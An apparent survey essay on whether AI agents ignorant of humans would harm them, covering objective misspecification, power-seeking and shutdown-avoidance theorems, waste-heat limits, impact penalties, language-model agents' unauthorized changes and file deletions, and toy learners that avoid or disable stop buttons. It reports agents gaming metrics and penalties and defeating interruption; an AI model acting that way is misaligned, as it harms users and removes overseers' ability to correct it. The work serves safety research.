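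Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, but they include only revenue and quality in the objective because well-being is extremely hard to measure. In the paper's simulation, total value rises, levels off and then falls, and it eventually falls whichever two of the four attributes the objective includes. Such a system can know a lot about people, since it predicts what they click on, and the damage comes from what its objective leaves out.

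An objective that includes everything people value can still lead to harm if its weights are wrong. In the factory example, suppose the objective counts a unit of output as ten times as valuable as a unit of clean air. The agent then stops at an output of about 4.18 and clean air of about 0.86, for a total of 5.05, still below the starting total of 6. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for worlds in which attributes can't grow without limit. They show that for any state in which nothing can improve without something else getting worse, however much people would dislike that state, some objective that rewards every attribute leads there. They don't show that training is likely to produce such an objective.

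If an agent held every unmentioned attribute at its current level, any gain on its objective would be a real gain. In the factory example it would stop at a total of 6.58, close to the best possible. The penalties on side effects that Kumar and Garrabrant want would have to approximate this for attributes nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting people revise the objective at regular intervals or switch the agent off. That can work if the agent doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't stop them from intervening.

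### Which assumptions weaken if the agent doesn't know about people

In both models, the agent completes its search. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this is close to assuming omniscience, and that a practical system might never find the plan that strips a region of its resources. Ignorance of people has little effect on whether a system finds that plan, because a system that doesn't know about people can search through pumps, alloys and reactor designs as thoroughly as one that does.

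Benson-Tilsen and Soares also assume that regions are separate. Nobody in h can walk into g and press a stop button, and nothing in g runs on electricity that people in h generate. The agent isn't part of the universe, so it can't damage itself by mistake. Neyer (2022) argues in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* that these simplifications undermine the conclusion. A real machine depends on power stations, chip factories and repair crews that it understands poorly, so it might treat everything around it gently to avoid destroying itself by accident. In the comments, Richard Ngo replied that this may be a good argument against suddenly killing people, but not against gradually replacing them with machines.

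Neyer's argument also requires an agent that knows it depends on things it doesn't understand. A human-blind system might not know that people keep its power on. Another commenter, Aaro Salosensaari, imagined a system that poorly understands where computing power comes from, so it copies itself into every available data centre, runs out of capacity and disrupts people's ability to produce more. Such a system's ignorance would endanger the system itself and also harm people.

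Ignorance of people most weakens the assumption that the agent can predict what its actions will yield. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that their model covers regions containing other agents only if the agent being modeled has general methods for predicting what will happen there. A system that does not know about humans has no such methods for people, who lock gates, hide things, call the police and fight back.

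Suppose we change the Bit Universe so that the agent must use one unit of energy on each attempt to burn a bit of h, and gets two units back if the attempt succeeds. In an empty region every attempt succeeds, for a net gain of one unit. If people foil 60% of the attempts, the agent gets back only 0.8 units on average. An agent that foresaw this would leave h alone, but a human-blind agent that expected h to behave like an empty region would try to burn its bits and lose energy. It would extract less than the theorems imply, but people would still have to endure its attempts. If it recorded the results, it would learn that attempts in h lose energy on average, and it would stop. It might also learn that attempts succeed more often at night, without having any concept of a sleeping guard.

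Ignorance of humans also makes trade harder. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades as long as trading yields more than seizing. A system that doesn't know about humans could buy things at posted prices, but it couldn't work out what people would accept for things without a price.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) offer more support for keeping a system ignorant in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, catastrophe results from competence, and an agent that knows nothing about the world is useless but harmless, like an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies there. Once an agent knows its environment well enough, designers would need an impractical amount of information about their own preferences to write a safe objective. If designers instead keep the agent's behaviour close enough to a harmless starting point, even a crude objective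 can do some good. Marklund and colleagues interpret common ways of doing this as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment.

But in this model, it is the agent's ignorance of its environment in general that protects people. A system that has mastered geology and chemical engineering already has much of the knowledge that makes an agent dangerous. Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI that maintains an electricity grid's software and is scored partly on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which risks a catastrophic blackout. To do this, the AI has to understand sensors and shutdowns, but it doesn't have to understand people.

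There is also a limit to how ignorant a capable agent can stay. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent can reliably achieve a wide range of goals with many steps, one can recover a model of its environment from its choices alone. When the agent has to choose between two incompatible goals, its choice shows which one it is more likely to achieve, and enough of these choices show how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. An agent that learns to carry out long plans in an inhabited region therefore learns to predict what usually happens there, including what people usually do, which is at least a crude model of humans.

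The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole environment and that the environment's rules don't change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the first assumption and extends the result to less general agents.

Such an agent can still miss rare events. Richens and colleagues bound the error in the recovered model by √(2P(1 − P)/(n − 1)) for an event with probability P and an agent that performs perfectly on goals of up to n steps. If n is 51, the bound is 10 percentage points for an event with a 50% chance and about 2 points for one with a 1% chance. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an agent that handles an ordinary working day well but treats a rare uprising as impossible.

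Mispredicting people reduces how much an agent can extract only if people's behaviour affects the yield. A company that pumps groundwater from under its own factory has to predict how rock, water and pressure will behave. Its pumping can dry up the wells in the next village even if all those predictions are correct.

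## How much an indifferent agent would take

An indifferent agent that takes one branch from where people live does them little harm. To endanger everyone, it would need both a use for an enormous amount of energy or material and the ability to get it.

### The energy it would take to ruin the Earth

Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that a powerful agent would leave the Earth alone, because so much energy is available here. A square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds roughly 10⁸ joules. Burning all the living matter on a plot would therefore yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. Yudkowsky's remark about usable atoms concerns the living matter, which is the smaller source over any longer period. An agent looking for energy would mainly want the land for solar panels, and farms and houses would be in the way.

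The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of 19 terawatts (trillion watts). The International Energy Agency's figure is 655 exajoules, or about 21 terawatts, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). An agent that covered all the world's land with 20%-efficient solar panels would leave no land for farming and would get roughly 3,400 terawatts, about 170 times what people use.

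Nuclear power needs much less land, but nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The Earth's surface measures about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so one extra watt of heat per square metre corresponds to 510 terawatts, about 25 times present human use. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the resulting warming with a simple balance, in which the planet heats up until it radiates as much energy as it receives. With an average surface temperature of 288 kelvins and 238 watts of absorbed sunlight per square metre, Q watts of waste heat per square metre cause a warming of

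ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

The thresholds in the table are ones that Balbi and Lingam take from earlier research.

| Waste heat (W/m²) | Power (terawatts) | Multiple of present human use | Warming | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 20 | 1 | 0.01 K | present level |
| 1 | 510 | 25 | 0.3 K | |
| 20 | 10,400 | 520 | 6 K | global collapse of biodiversity |
| 42 | 21,500 | 1,100 | 12 K | large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals |
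| 172 | 88,000 | 4,400 | 42 K | loss of much of the planet's liquid water |

These estimates are probably low, because the formula leaves out changes in the atmosphere that the warming would cause. Ground-based solar power adds less heat, because most of the sunlight it uses would have warmed the planet anyway. In the ideal case, it adds about 30% as much heat for the same power.

An agent could therefore use 25 times as much energy as humanity does now and add only a little over a third as much heat as the 2.7 watts per square metre that greenhouse gases already add. The heat becomes catastrophic after about nine doublings of today's energy use, which would take about 370 years at 2025's growth rate of 1.7%. If an agent's factories built more factories and its energy use doubled every year, it would reach that point about nine years after matching humanity's current use. The agent would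 have its own reason to limit the heat, because machines fail when they get too hot, but computer chips can run at 70 °C, a temperature people can't survive.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that having far more energy available elsewhere wouldn't stop an agent from using the Earth's. An agent that harvests sunlight in the asteroid belt could harvest it on Earth too, unless stripping the Earth takes more resources than it yields. Their model makes this argument look stronger than it is, because the agent can act in every region at every step. A real agent has to choose where to send its next machine, so it has a reason to leave the Earth until later as long as there are better sites elsewhere. However, an AI built on Earth would need the Earth's resources to reach the asteroids.

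### Whether it would go that far

Power is useful for most goals, but that doesn't mean most agents would pursue it, let alone pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs this last claim, and that its defenders have mostly supported weaker ones. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

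An indifferent agent has no scruples about how much it takes. Only drawbacks for its own objective, such as effort, delay and the risk of failure, can hold it back, though these can be large. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow remarks that being a billionaire would help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

Thorstad disagrees with the pessimists mainly about whether anyone will build an agent this indifferent. It is easy to imagine a slightly misaligned system, such as one that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea, but catastrophe requires a system that gives human disempowerment far too little weight or has some other goal strong enough to outweigh it. In an example of Stuart Russell's, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials.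 When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, it refused and said its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. He concludes that systems with this much moral understanding are much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal.

A human-blind system can't give that answer. It may know a lot about cells, compounds and growth rates, but it can't distinguish a volunteer from a victim, or a patient from a dish of tissue, so as far as it can tell, giving everyone tumours is a way to run more trials at once. It also can't work out what its makers meant by "cure cancer", so they have to write the objective out in full. Thorstad concedes that dramatic errors are easy to understand when designers have to formalize a goal and code it by hand. His reassurance therefore applies to chatbots and their successors, and it is a reason not to withhold models of humans.

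It may apply only partly even to them. GPT-4o's reply shows that it can recognize a monstrous plan when somebody describes one, but not that an agent built on the same model would notice such a plan among its own and drop it. Still, a system that understands the objection has at least some chance of acting on it.

### Counting objectives

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known mathematical argument about AI and power. It defines power as the best score an agent can achieve from a given position, averaged over many possible objectives. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room and settle in one of two spots. Each of these three end states gets a random score between 0 and 1. A single state scores 1/2 on average, while the better of two states scores 2/3, so the agent has more power in the room than it does when shut down.

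Any three different scores can be assigned to the three states in six orders. The top score falls inside the room in four of them, so an agent that cares only about where it ends up will go in, and in the other two it will shut down. If the room had 99 spots, 99% of the assignments would favour going in. The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the world. If one part contains a copy of all the options in the other, then at least as many reassignments of any set of scores favour the action with more options as favour the alternative. Shutdown leaves an agent with a single option, so most objectives, counted this way, favour avoiding it.

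More power doesn't always make an action more likely to be best. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample in which one action leads to a position with power 3/4 and another to a position with power 2/3, but the first action is best for only a third of objectives. The more powerful position can be a detour, just as a motorway junction gives a driver a wider choice of towns but is out of the way for anyone going to the nearest two.

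Thorstad raises three objections. First, the theorem concerns shutdown, and an agent might avoid being shut down in order to save whales. Second, the count depends on how the modeller divides up the world. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the room, so by the same theorem most objectives favour going there. Third, if a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

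His third objection is that agents act on the objectives they have, not on rearrangements of them. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 is unlikely to have those two values swapped. This seems to me his most serious objection to using the theorem as a forecast.

This objection makes it unnecessary to count objectives for a human-blind factory designer, because the designer's owners wrote its objective, which is the number of parts made. More energy lets the agent make more parts for as long as it can find metal and build machines. An objective like this is dangerous whether or not most objectives are. Thorstad also expects an intelligent agent to learn from its training that disempowering humanity would be worse than shutting down, but a human-blind agent's training contains nothing that could teach it this.

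### Random desires and near-absolute power

Gallow asks what a superintelligence, whom he calls Sia, would do if her desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds three biases: she somewhat favours plans that leave less to chance, she often prefers to keep her current desires, and she favours choices that lead to more choices later. None of these is a tendency to seize resources or even to stay alive. For example, the third bias favours playing Russian roulette if Sia gets another choice only by playing and surviving. Gallow concludes that the biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. He adds that a bias can make an outcome more likely without making it likely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion favour round ones, for instance, but hardly anyone will pick exactly 500,000,000.

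Sia differs from an indifferent agent because her random desires cover everything, including what happens to people. She is as likely to want them to flourish as to want them gone. An agent that cares only about the number of factory parts has no preference about people either way, so even a small gain in parts can determine how it treats them.

The bias towards certainty that Gallow describes also restrains an agent less if it doesn't know about people. He points out that a plan to eliminate humanity may depend on how humanity responds, which leaves a lot to chance and makes Sia less likely to choose it. Suppose she has three plans, each with one certain result. Each plan then has a 33% chance of suiting her best. If one of them is to clear an inhabited valley, and she foresees four equally likely outcomes depending on what the inhabitants do, its chance falls to about 28% (assuming her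 desires follow a normal distribution). If she doesn't know about people, she foresees no response, so the chance stays slightly higher, at 33%.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that agents seek power. He defines an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and more. If the range is wider in every direction, practically every agent will choose that position and accept some risk to reach it.

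Most real choices involve giving something up, and then it may be impossible to rank the options by power without knowing the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three at 1/3 each. Another lets it raise the probability of any one to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better with the first option, which guarantees an outcome it likes, while the second gives it a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome does better with the second option, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3.

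These difficulties mostly disappear if an agent can get close to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome it chooses. Such power would help with nearly every goal, so Tarsney thinks the argument is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of getting it. The argument is much less useful in a world of many competing powers, where grabbing more power is risky and takes a lot of resources.

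A human-blind agent may be wrong about which of these worlds it lives in, because it mistakes inhabited places for empty ones. Tarsney's argument therefore gives some reason to expect such agents to make reckless attempts while they are still too weak to succeed.

### Reasons to spare people

Some of the other reasons for an AI to leave people alone can apply even if it has no concept of people, but only in a reduced form.

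Trade at posted prices is the easiest case, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent would trade for gain only if it isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

*Fear of retaliation* depends on foresight. A human-blind agent can learn from its losses if people's responses are frequent and mild, as in the altered Bit Universe. But it can't foresee a response that people have never carried out, such as bombing every data centre if it drains a reservoir, because it doesn't know people exist. People would have to carry out the threat. The agent would be easier to defeat because it hadn't prepared for them, but its ignorance wouldn't reduce how much it tried to take.

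Slight kindness could be enough to protect people if the agent had enough energy available. The Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Suppose an agent's score is proportional to the energy it collects, and it expects to collect nearly all the Sun's light. Leaving the Earth its sunlight would then lower the score by less than one part in two billion. If the agent gave people more weight than that, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem about slight concern would no longer guarantee that it takes the sunlight anyway. People are in more danger earlier, when the agent has only the Earth to build with and sparing them would slow it down. Waiting a century would be a small loss to an agent that plans to use the Sun for billions of years, unless it discounts the future steeply.

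Even a slightly kind agent has to be kind to something, and a human-blind agent can't care about people as such. A crude substitute may go wrong. If designers gave the agent a slight preference for warm, moving bodies, it could satisfy that preference with cattle alone. A general reluctance to disturb its surroundings looks more promising because it requires no list of what matters.

### Bounded tasks

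The best reply is that a narrow tool with a limited task never comes close to taking enough to harm people. Gallow's robot that fetches milk as fast as possible has no use for a continent of solar panels. Benson-Tilsen and Soares allow for this. Their conclusion applies to powerful, autonomous agents that maximize something, and they mention limited optimization and tools with little autonomy as ways to avoid it.

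A limited target doesn't always limit how much an agent takes. Suppose the factory designer has to deliver a million parts by December, and its objective is to maximize the probability of success. Any one production line can do the job, but each has an independent 10% chance of breaking down. One line gives a 90% chance of success, two give 99% and three give 99.9%. No number of lines gives 100%, so another line always raises the probability a little.

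A penalty for using resources solves this. If each production line lowers the score by 0.1 percentage points, the designer stops at three, because a fourth would add only 0.09 points. This works even if the designer knows nothing about people. In the milk example, time has the same effect. But a penalty limits only the use of the resources it covers. If it covers production lines but not river water, the designer will limit the number of lines but won't conserve water.

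Another approach is to have the agent accept any plan that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that this may not be safe, because building a second, powerful agent to pursue the goal would count as good enough.

A designer that knows nothing about humans can still put a solvent vent beside a school, but if it has a sensible budget and a fixed target, it has no reason to build nine doublings' worth of power stations. These limits on its task would protect people about as well if the designer knew all about humans. Narrow knowledge doesn't provide such limits. A company that asks for as many parts as possible, year after year, has set an open-ended task even if its factory designer knows only about steel and motors.

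## Experiments on side effects in simple worlds

The proofs about indifferent agents assume a complete search. Agents that learn by trial and error miss many options, so experiments are needed to find out whether they also damage things their reward leaves out. The simplest experiments use *grid worlds*, small simulated boards on which an agent moves from square to square. An agent trained in a grid world has encountered only the board.

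### The box in the corner

In the side-effects world of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and loses one point per step. A box blocks the way, and the agent can push it but not pull it. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can't get it out again. The agent could instead take a slightly longer route and push the box to the right, where it can still be moved back.

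The experimenters keep a second score that the agent never receives. It equals the reward, minus 5 points if the box ends up against a wall or minus 10 if it ends up in a corner. They trained two standard learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. Both learned to earn a high reward and pushed the box into the corner.

Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017), in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, call such failures unsurprising, because nobody had designed these agents to avoid them. But the experiment shows that a small incentive can be enough, since the agents did permanent damage to save a few points out of 50.

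### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) uses a world that allows more kinds of damage than a world with one box. It is built from Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. Some patterns stay still, some oscillate, and some fall apart when anything touches them, so one careless move can spread damage across the board.

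The agent walks around and adds or removes living cells. It earns three points for each cell it creates in a blue target area, one for each red cell it removes, and one for reaching the exit. Green patterns, many of them fragile, don't affect its reward. To measure damage, the experimenters also run the board without the agent. They then calculate how many green cells they would have to add, remove or move, and how far, to turn one outcome into the other. They scale the result so that 0 means no damage and 1 means the most damage possible.

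Agents trained on reward alone got 76% of the available points for removing red cells, with a damage score of 0.27, and 48% for creating patterns, with a damage score of 0.35. The damage was worst, at 0.62, when they only had to walk to the exit. They could have gone through yellow patterns that grow back, but it was easier to walk through fragile green ones.

Wainwright and Eckersley attribute some of the damage to clumsiness but most of it to the reward, which gave the agents no reason to spare the green cells. Early in training, damage fell by 30–50% as the agents learned to concentrate on their tasks. After that, they kept getting better at the tasks without getting any safer.

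### A penalty on impact

Designers could subtract points for every green cell lost, but that would protect only green cells. An *impact penalty*, the kind of safeguard Kumar and Garrabrant want, penalizes the agent for changing its surroundings in general and does not require a model of humans.

The simplest side-effect penalty penalizes the agent by a fixed amount for each cell that differs from its starting state. Wainwright and Eckersley tested this on boards that stay still unless the agent acts, and on boards with "spawners" that keep producing yellow cells at random.

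| Task | Penalty per changed cell | Points earned | Damage to green | Damage to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove red cells, still board | 0 | 76% | 0.27 | – |
| | 1 | 70% | 0.19 | – |
| | 2 | 53% | 0.10 | – |
| Remove red cells, board with spawners | 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

On the still board, the penalty made the agent complete less of its task but cause fewer side effects. On the board with spawners, a small penalty made the agent far more destructive, because new yellow cells counted as changes and it could prevent them by destroying the spawners. (A yellow score of about 0.1 is only random variation.) A larger penalty stopped it from doing almost anything.

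*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, charges the agent for changing what it could still achieve. Designers give the agent some extra objectives, called auxiliary objectives, which can be entirely random. The agent doesn't pursue them, but it pays whenever an action makes them easier or harder to pursue. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use this formula:

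R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here, s is the current state, a is an action, and R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking it. There are n auxiliary objectives. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to earn on objective i if it took action a now and then pursued only that objective. ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the agent with the box has two auxiliary objectives, one for having the box in the middle of the room and one for the agent standing in the far corner. If it does nothing now, it could still earn 8 on the first and 6 on the second. Pushing the box down would lower these to 0 and 5, an average change of 4.5. Pushing it right would lower them to 7 and 5, an average change of 1. To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats each route as a single action, with a reward of 10 for down and 9 for right.

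| λ | Push down | Push right | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.55 | 8.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | −35 | −1 | 0 |

With a weight of 0.1, the agent still wedges the box into the corner; with a weight of 1, it takes the longer route; and with a weight of 10, it stays where it is. Neither objective describes what the designers want, but both work because wedging the box rules out many futures at once, and almost any objective depends on some of them.

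For SafeLife, Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary objective. They let an agent wander at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress what the agent saw into one number, and made that number the objective. The table compares agents trained with the resulting penalty to agents trained by the same algorithm without one.

| Task | Reward | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, still board | higher | 28% as much |
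| Create patterns, still board with more green cells | lower | 63% as much |
| Create patterns, board with spawners | 11% higher | 39% as much |
| Remove red cells, still board | about equal | about 75% as much |

These are good results for an objective that nobody chose for its meaning. On the board with spawners, agents with a simple penalty on changed cells usually earned no reward. But AUP still left between a quarter and three quarters of the damage, even on the boards its agents had trained on. Its inventors also can't fully explain why it works. In the small grid worlds, adding auxiliary objectives made the agent safer, but in SafeLife agents did well with one and surprisingly badly with four or eight.

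### Choosing what to compare with

Every impact penalty needs a *baseline*, a state of the world against which to measure change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show how a reasonable-looking baseline can make an agent behave worse. (Kumar is one of the authors.)

The example for the starting state is a sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. Without a penalty, the agent mostly left the dish alone. When the experimenters penalized it for losing access to states it could have reached at the start, it took the dish off the belt, because the dish could not be restored once eaten. The agent had no concept of a customer or hunger, and a rule meant to prevent harm led it to deprive the customer of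 a meal.

The penalty could instead be based on how much the world differs from how it would be if the agent had never acted. In another test, the agent earned its reward by lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, an intact vase counted as a change. With most versions of this penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a system that earned its reward for reviving a patient could lower its penalty by letting the patient die afterwards.

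AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes the incentive to undo good work. But doing nothing isn't always safe. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving on a winding road would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing would cause a crash that spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley add that such an agent might find it least disruptive to let go of the wheel. Designers can choose a better default, such as following the road, but then they need to know which default is safe for each task.

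The penalty also has to increase with the amount of damage. If it depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, then once the agent has broken one vase, breaking more adds no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with this kind of penalty still pushed the box into the corner, whatever the baseline. Agents did not do this when the penalty counted how many states or objectives became harder to reach.

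Even with a good baseline, too much weight on the penalty prevents useful work. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues found that the agent stopped moving when the penalty was weighted heavily. *RLVP* (2026) reports an extreme case, which it calls the inaction trap. When researchers trained a system on a penalty alone, with no reward for the outcome, its success at the task fell to zero in every run.

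### People as one more thing not to disturb

One of the grid worlds in *Conservative Agency* contains a "human", a block that paces back and forth and vanishes if the agent bumps into it. An ordinary agent walks into the block on its way to the goal, but an agent with the AUP penalty avoids it. Once the block is gone, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, which lowers the reward it could get on many random objectives. Turner and colleagues didn't have to tell the agent that the block mattered or what a human is.

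This penalty protects only what appears in the agent's model of the world. If the factory designer's simulator contains nothing but steel, motors and conveyor belts, its auxiliary objectives can't depend on workers, so a worker's death changes none of them. If the simulator also includes people as moving objects, the penalty discourages the designer from removing them. It does little to discourage locking them in if the designer could easily let them out again. A worker's death might also look reversible if the company would hire a replacement within a week, since the floor would soon hold the same number of moving objects.

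The penalty preserves the agent's options, but harming people doesn't always reduce those options. Solvent fumes can damage children's lungs without making any factory layout harder to build. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary objectives don't reflect. The penalty can also discourage help, because it applies when objectives become easier to achieve as well as when they become harder.

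People can therefore get some protection, mainly against being knocked down or cleared away, without being represented as people. To protect their health or freedom, designers would have to use knowledge about people to choose variables that track these things, such as the count of hospital injuries in the earlier factory example.

### From grid worlds to powerful systems

The failures in these experiments probably carry over to stronger systems better than the remedies do. An agent pushes the box into the corner because its reward omits the box, and making the agent more intelligent wouldn't change that reward. A penalty for side effects is less reliable because an agent can lower it without reducing the harm, for example by putting the vase back on the belt, and a stronger search could find subtler ways. The SafeLife agents were small networks that struggled even to do their assigned tasks,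 so their results are little evidence of how well the penalty would work in stronger systems.

The damage scores also don't show how much damage real machines would do, because the experimenters deliberately placed fragile patterns near the targets. Doing nothing has a clear meaning on a grid, and nobody on the board resists, complains or gets hurt. *AI Safety Gridworlds* points out that a set of tests can reveal problems but can't prove there are none.

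### Side effects of language-model agents

More recent studies test language-model agents that read and change people's real files and accounts. These agents know a lot about people, so the results show whether that knowledge is enough to prevent side effects.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorized, and a program checks every change the agent makes against the list. One example of an unauthorized change is sending invitations to outside partners when the user asked only to move a meeting. Agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in about half of those runs people outside the organization could see the result.

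Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. That figure overstates the problem somewhat, because it includes ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two emails fit that description. The agent should ask which one the user means, and any change it makes before asking counts as a violation. On clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. Neither figure measures how much harm the changes did.

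Models that were equally good at the tasks differed widely in how often they made unauthorized changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both achieved about 88% of the goals, but DeepSeek V3.2 made such changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, 5.5%. All these models can predict that a customer will read an email, so ignorance of people can't explain the difference.

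*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits in which AI agents damaged or leaked files. Agents overwrote files in 44% of these cases and deleted files, including whole drives and home directories, in 39%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. These are shares of known cases, so they don't show how often agents cause such damage. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes agents that deleted backups as clutter, although the user had asked for nothing harmful.

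Weaker agents can look safer than they are. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested nine models on 90 computer tasks designed to reveal whether they pursue a goal even when it is unsafe or infeasible. Smaller models seemed to do less harm, but only because they were less able to carry out their plans.

The remedies for these agents mostly rely on someone who understands what the user wants. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the AUP penalty but replace its auxiliary objectives with scores from other language models. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a policy of asking for confirmation reduced unauthorized changes by 52–71% in three models, but it also lowered the share of goals they achieved by 13–17 percentage points. A human-blind system could follow a fixed rule to stop and wait for approval, but it would have to do so before every change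 because it couldn't tell which ones a user would want to hear about.

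## Experiments on defeating interruption without knowing who interrupts

Impact penalties and approval rules work only while people can still step in. The factory designer that puts emergency stops out of reach is a thought experiment, but in several toy experiments, learners came to avoid or disable an interruption without representing the person causing it.

### Stop buttons and ice

A hypothetical delivery cart learns by trial and error to cross a warehouse. It earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses one point per step, and each run ends after at most 100 steps. The straight route takes 10 steps and a detour takes 16. On an empty floor, the straight route earns 40 points and the detour 34, so the cart learns to go straight.

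Adding a patch of ice to the straight route makes the cart get stuck there half the time. A stuck cart loses a point per step until the run ends, for a total of −100. The straight route then earns 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−100) = −30 points on average, so the cart learns to take the detour.

If the ice is replaced by a worker who presses a stop button on half the cart's trips, because the cart might otherwise hit a colleague, the cart's rewards stay exactly the same, so it learns the same detour. It only has to learn that crossing one stretch of floor tends to reduce its reward. With these numbers, the detour earns more reward on average when the worker stops the cart on more than about 4% of its trips.

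If the detour happens to cross a plate that disables the stop button, the cart has learned to disable the button. Learning favours this route because it defeats the worker's check, which makes the failure adversarial even though the cart has no representation of workers.

### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for ways to keep a learner from adapting like this. In their example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so a trip outside brings only 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay inside, although its owners consider the outdoor work more important.

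Their first step is to make an interruption take over the agent's actions for a while, instead of changing the world around it. The operator might force a robot to stand still, for example, or to back away from a cliff. The agent then chooses action a with probability

θₜ · I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜ · I(h)) · π(a | h)

Here h is everything that has happened so far, π is the agent's own policy (its rule for choosing actions), and π_INT is the policy the interruption imposes. I(h) is 1 when the operator calls for an interruption and 0 otherwise, and θₜ is the probability that the call takes effect at step t.

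An agent is *safely interruptible* if, in the long run, its own policy still becomes as good as the best policy for a world with no further interruptions. Whatever triggers the interruptions and whatever they make the agent do, this must hold for some sequence of θₜ that rises towards 1.

The definition lets some button presses fail early on, because an agent that people always stop at the same spot may never learn what lies beyond it. Under one schedule that satisfies Orseau and Armstrong's proofs, θₜ = 1 − 1/log t, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such slow schedules guard against the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step. A faster schedule may be enough in practice.

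### What Q-learning and Sarsa learn from

Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic algorithms for learning by trial and error. Both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′)
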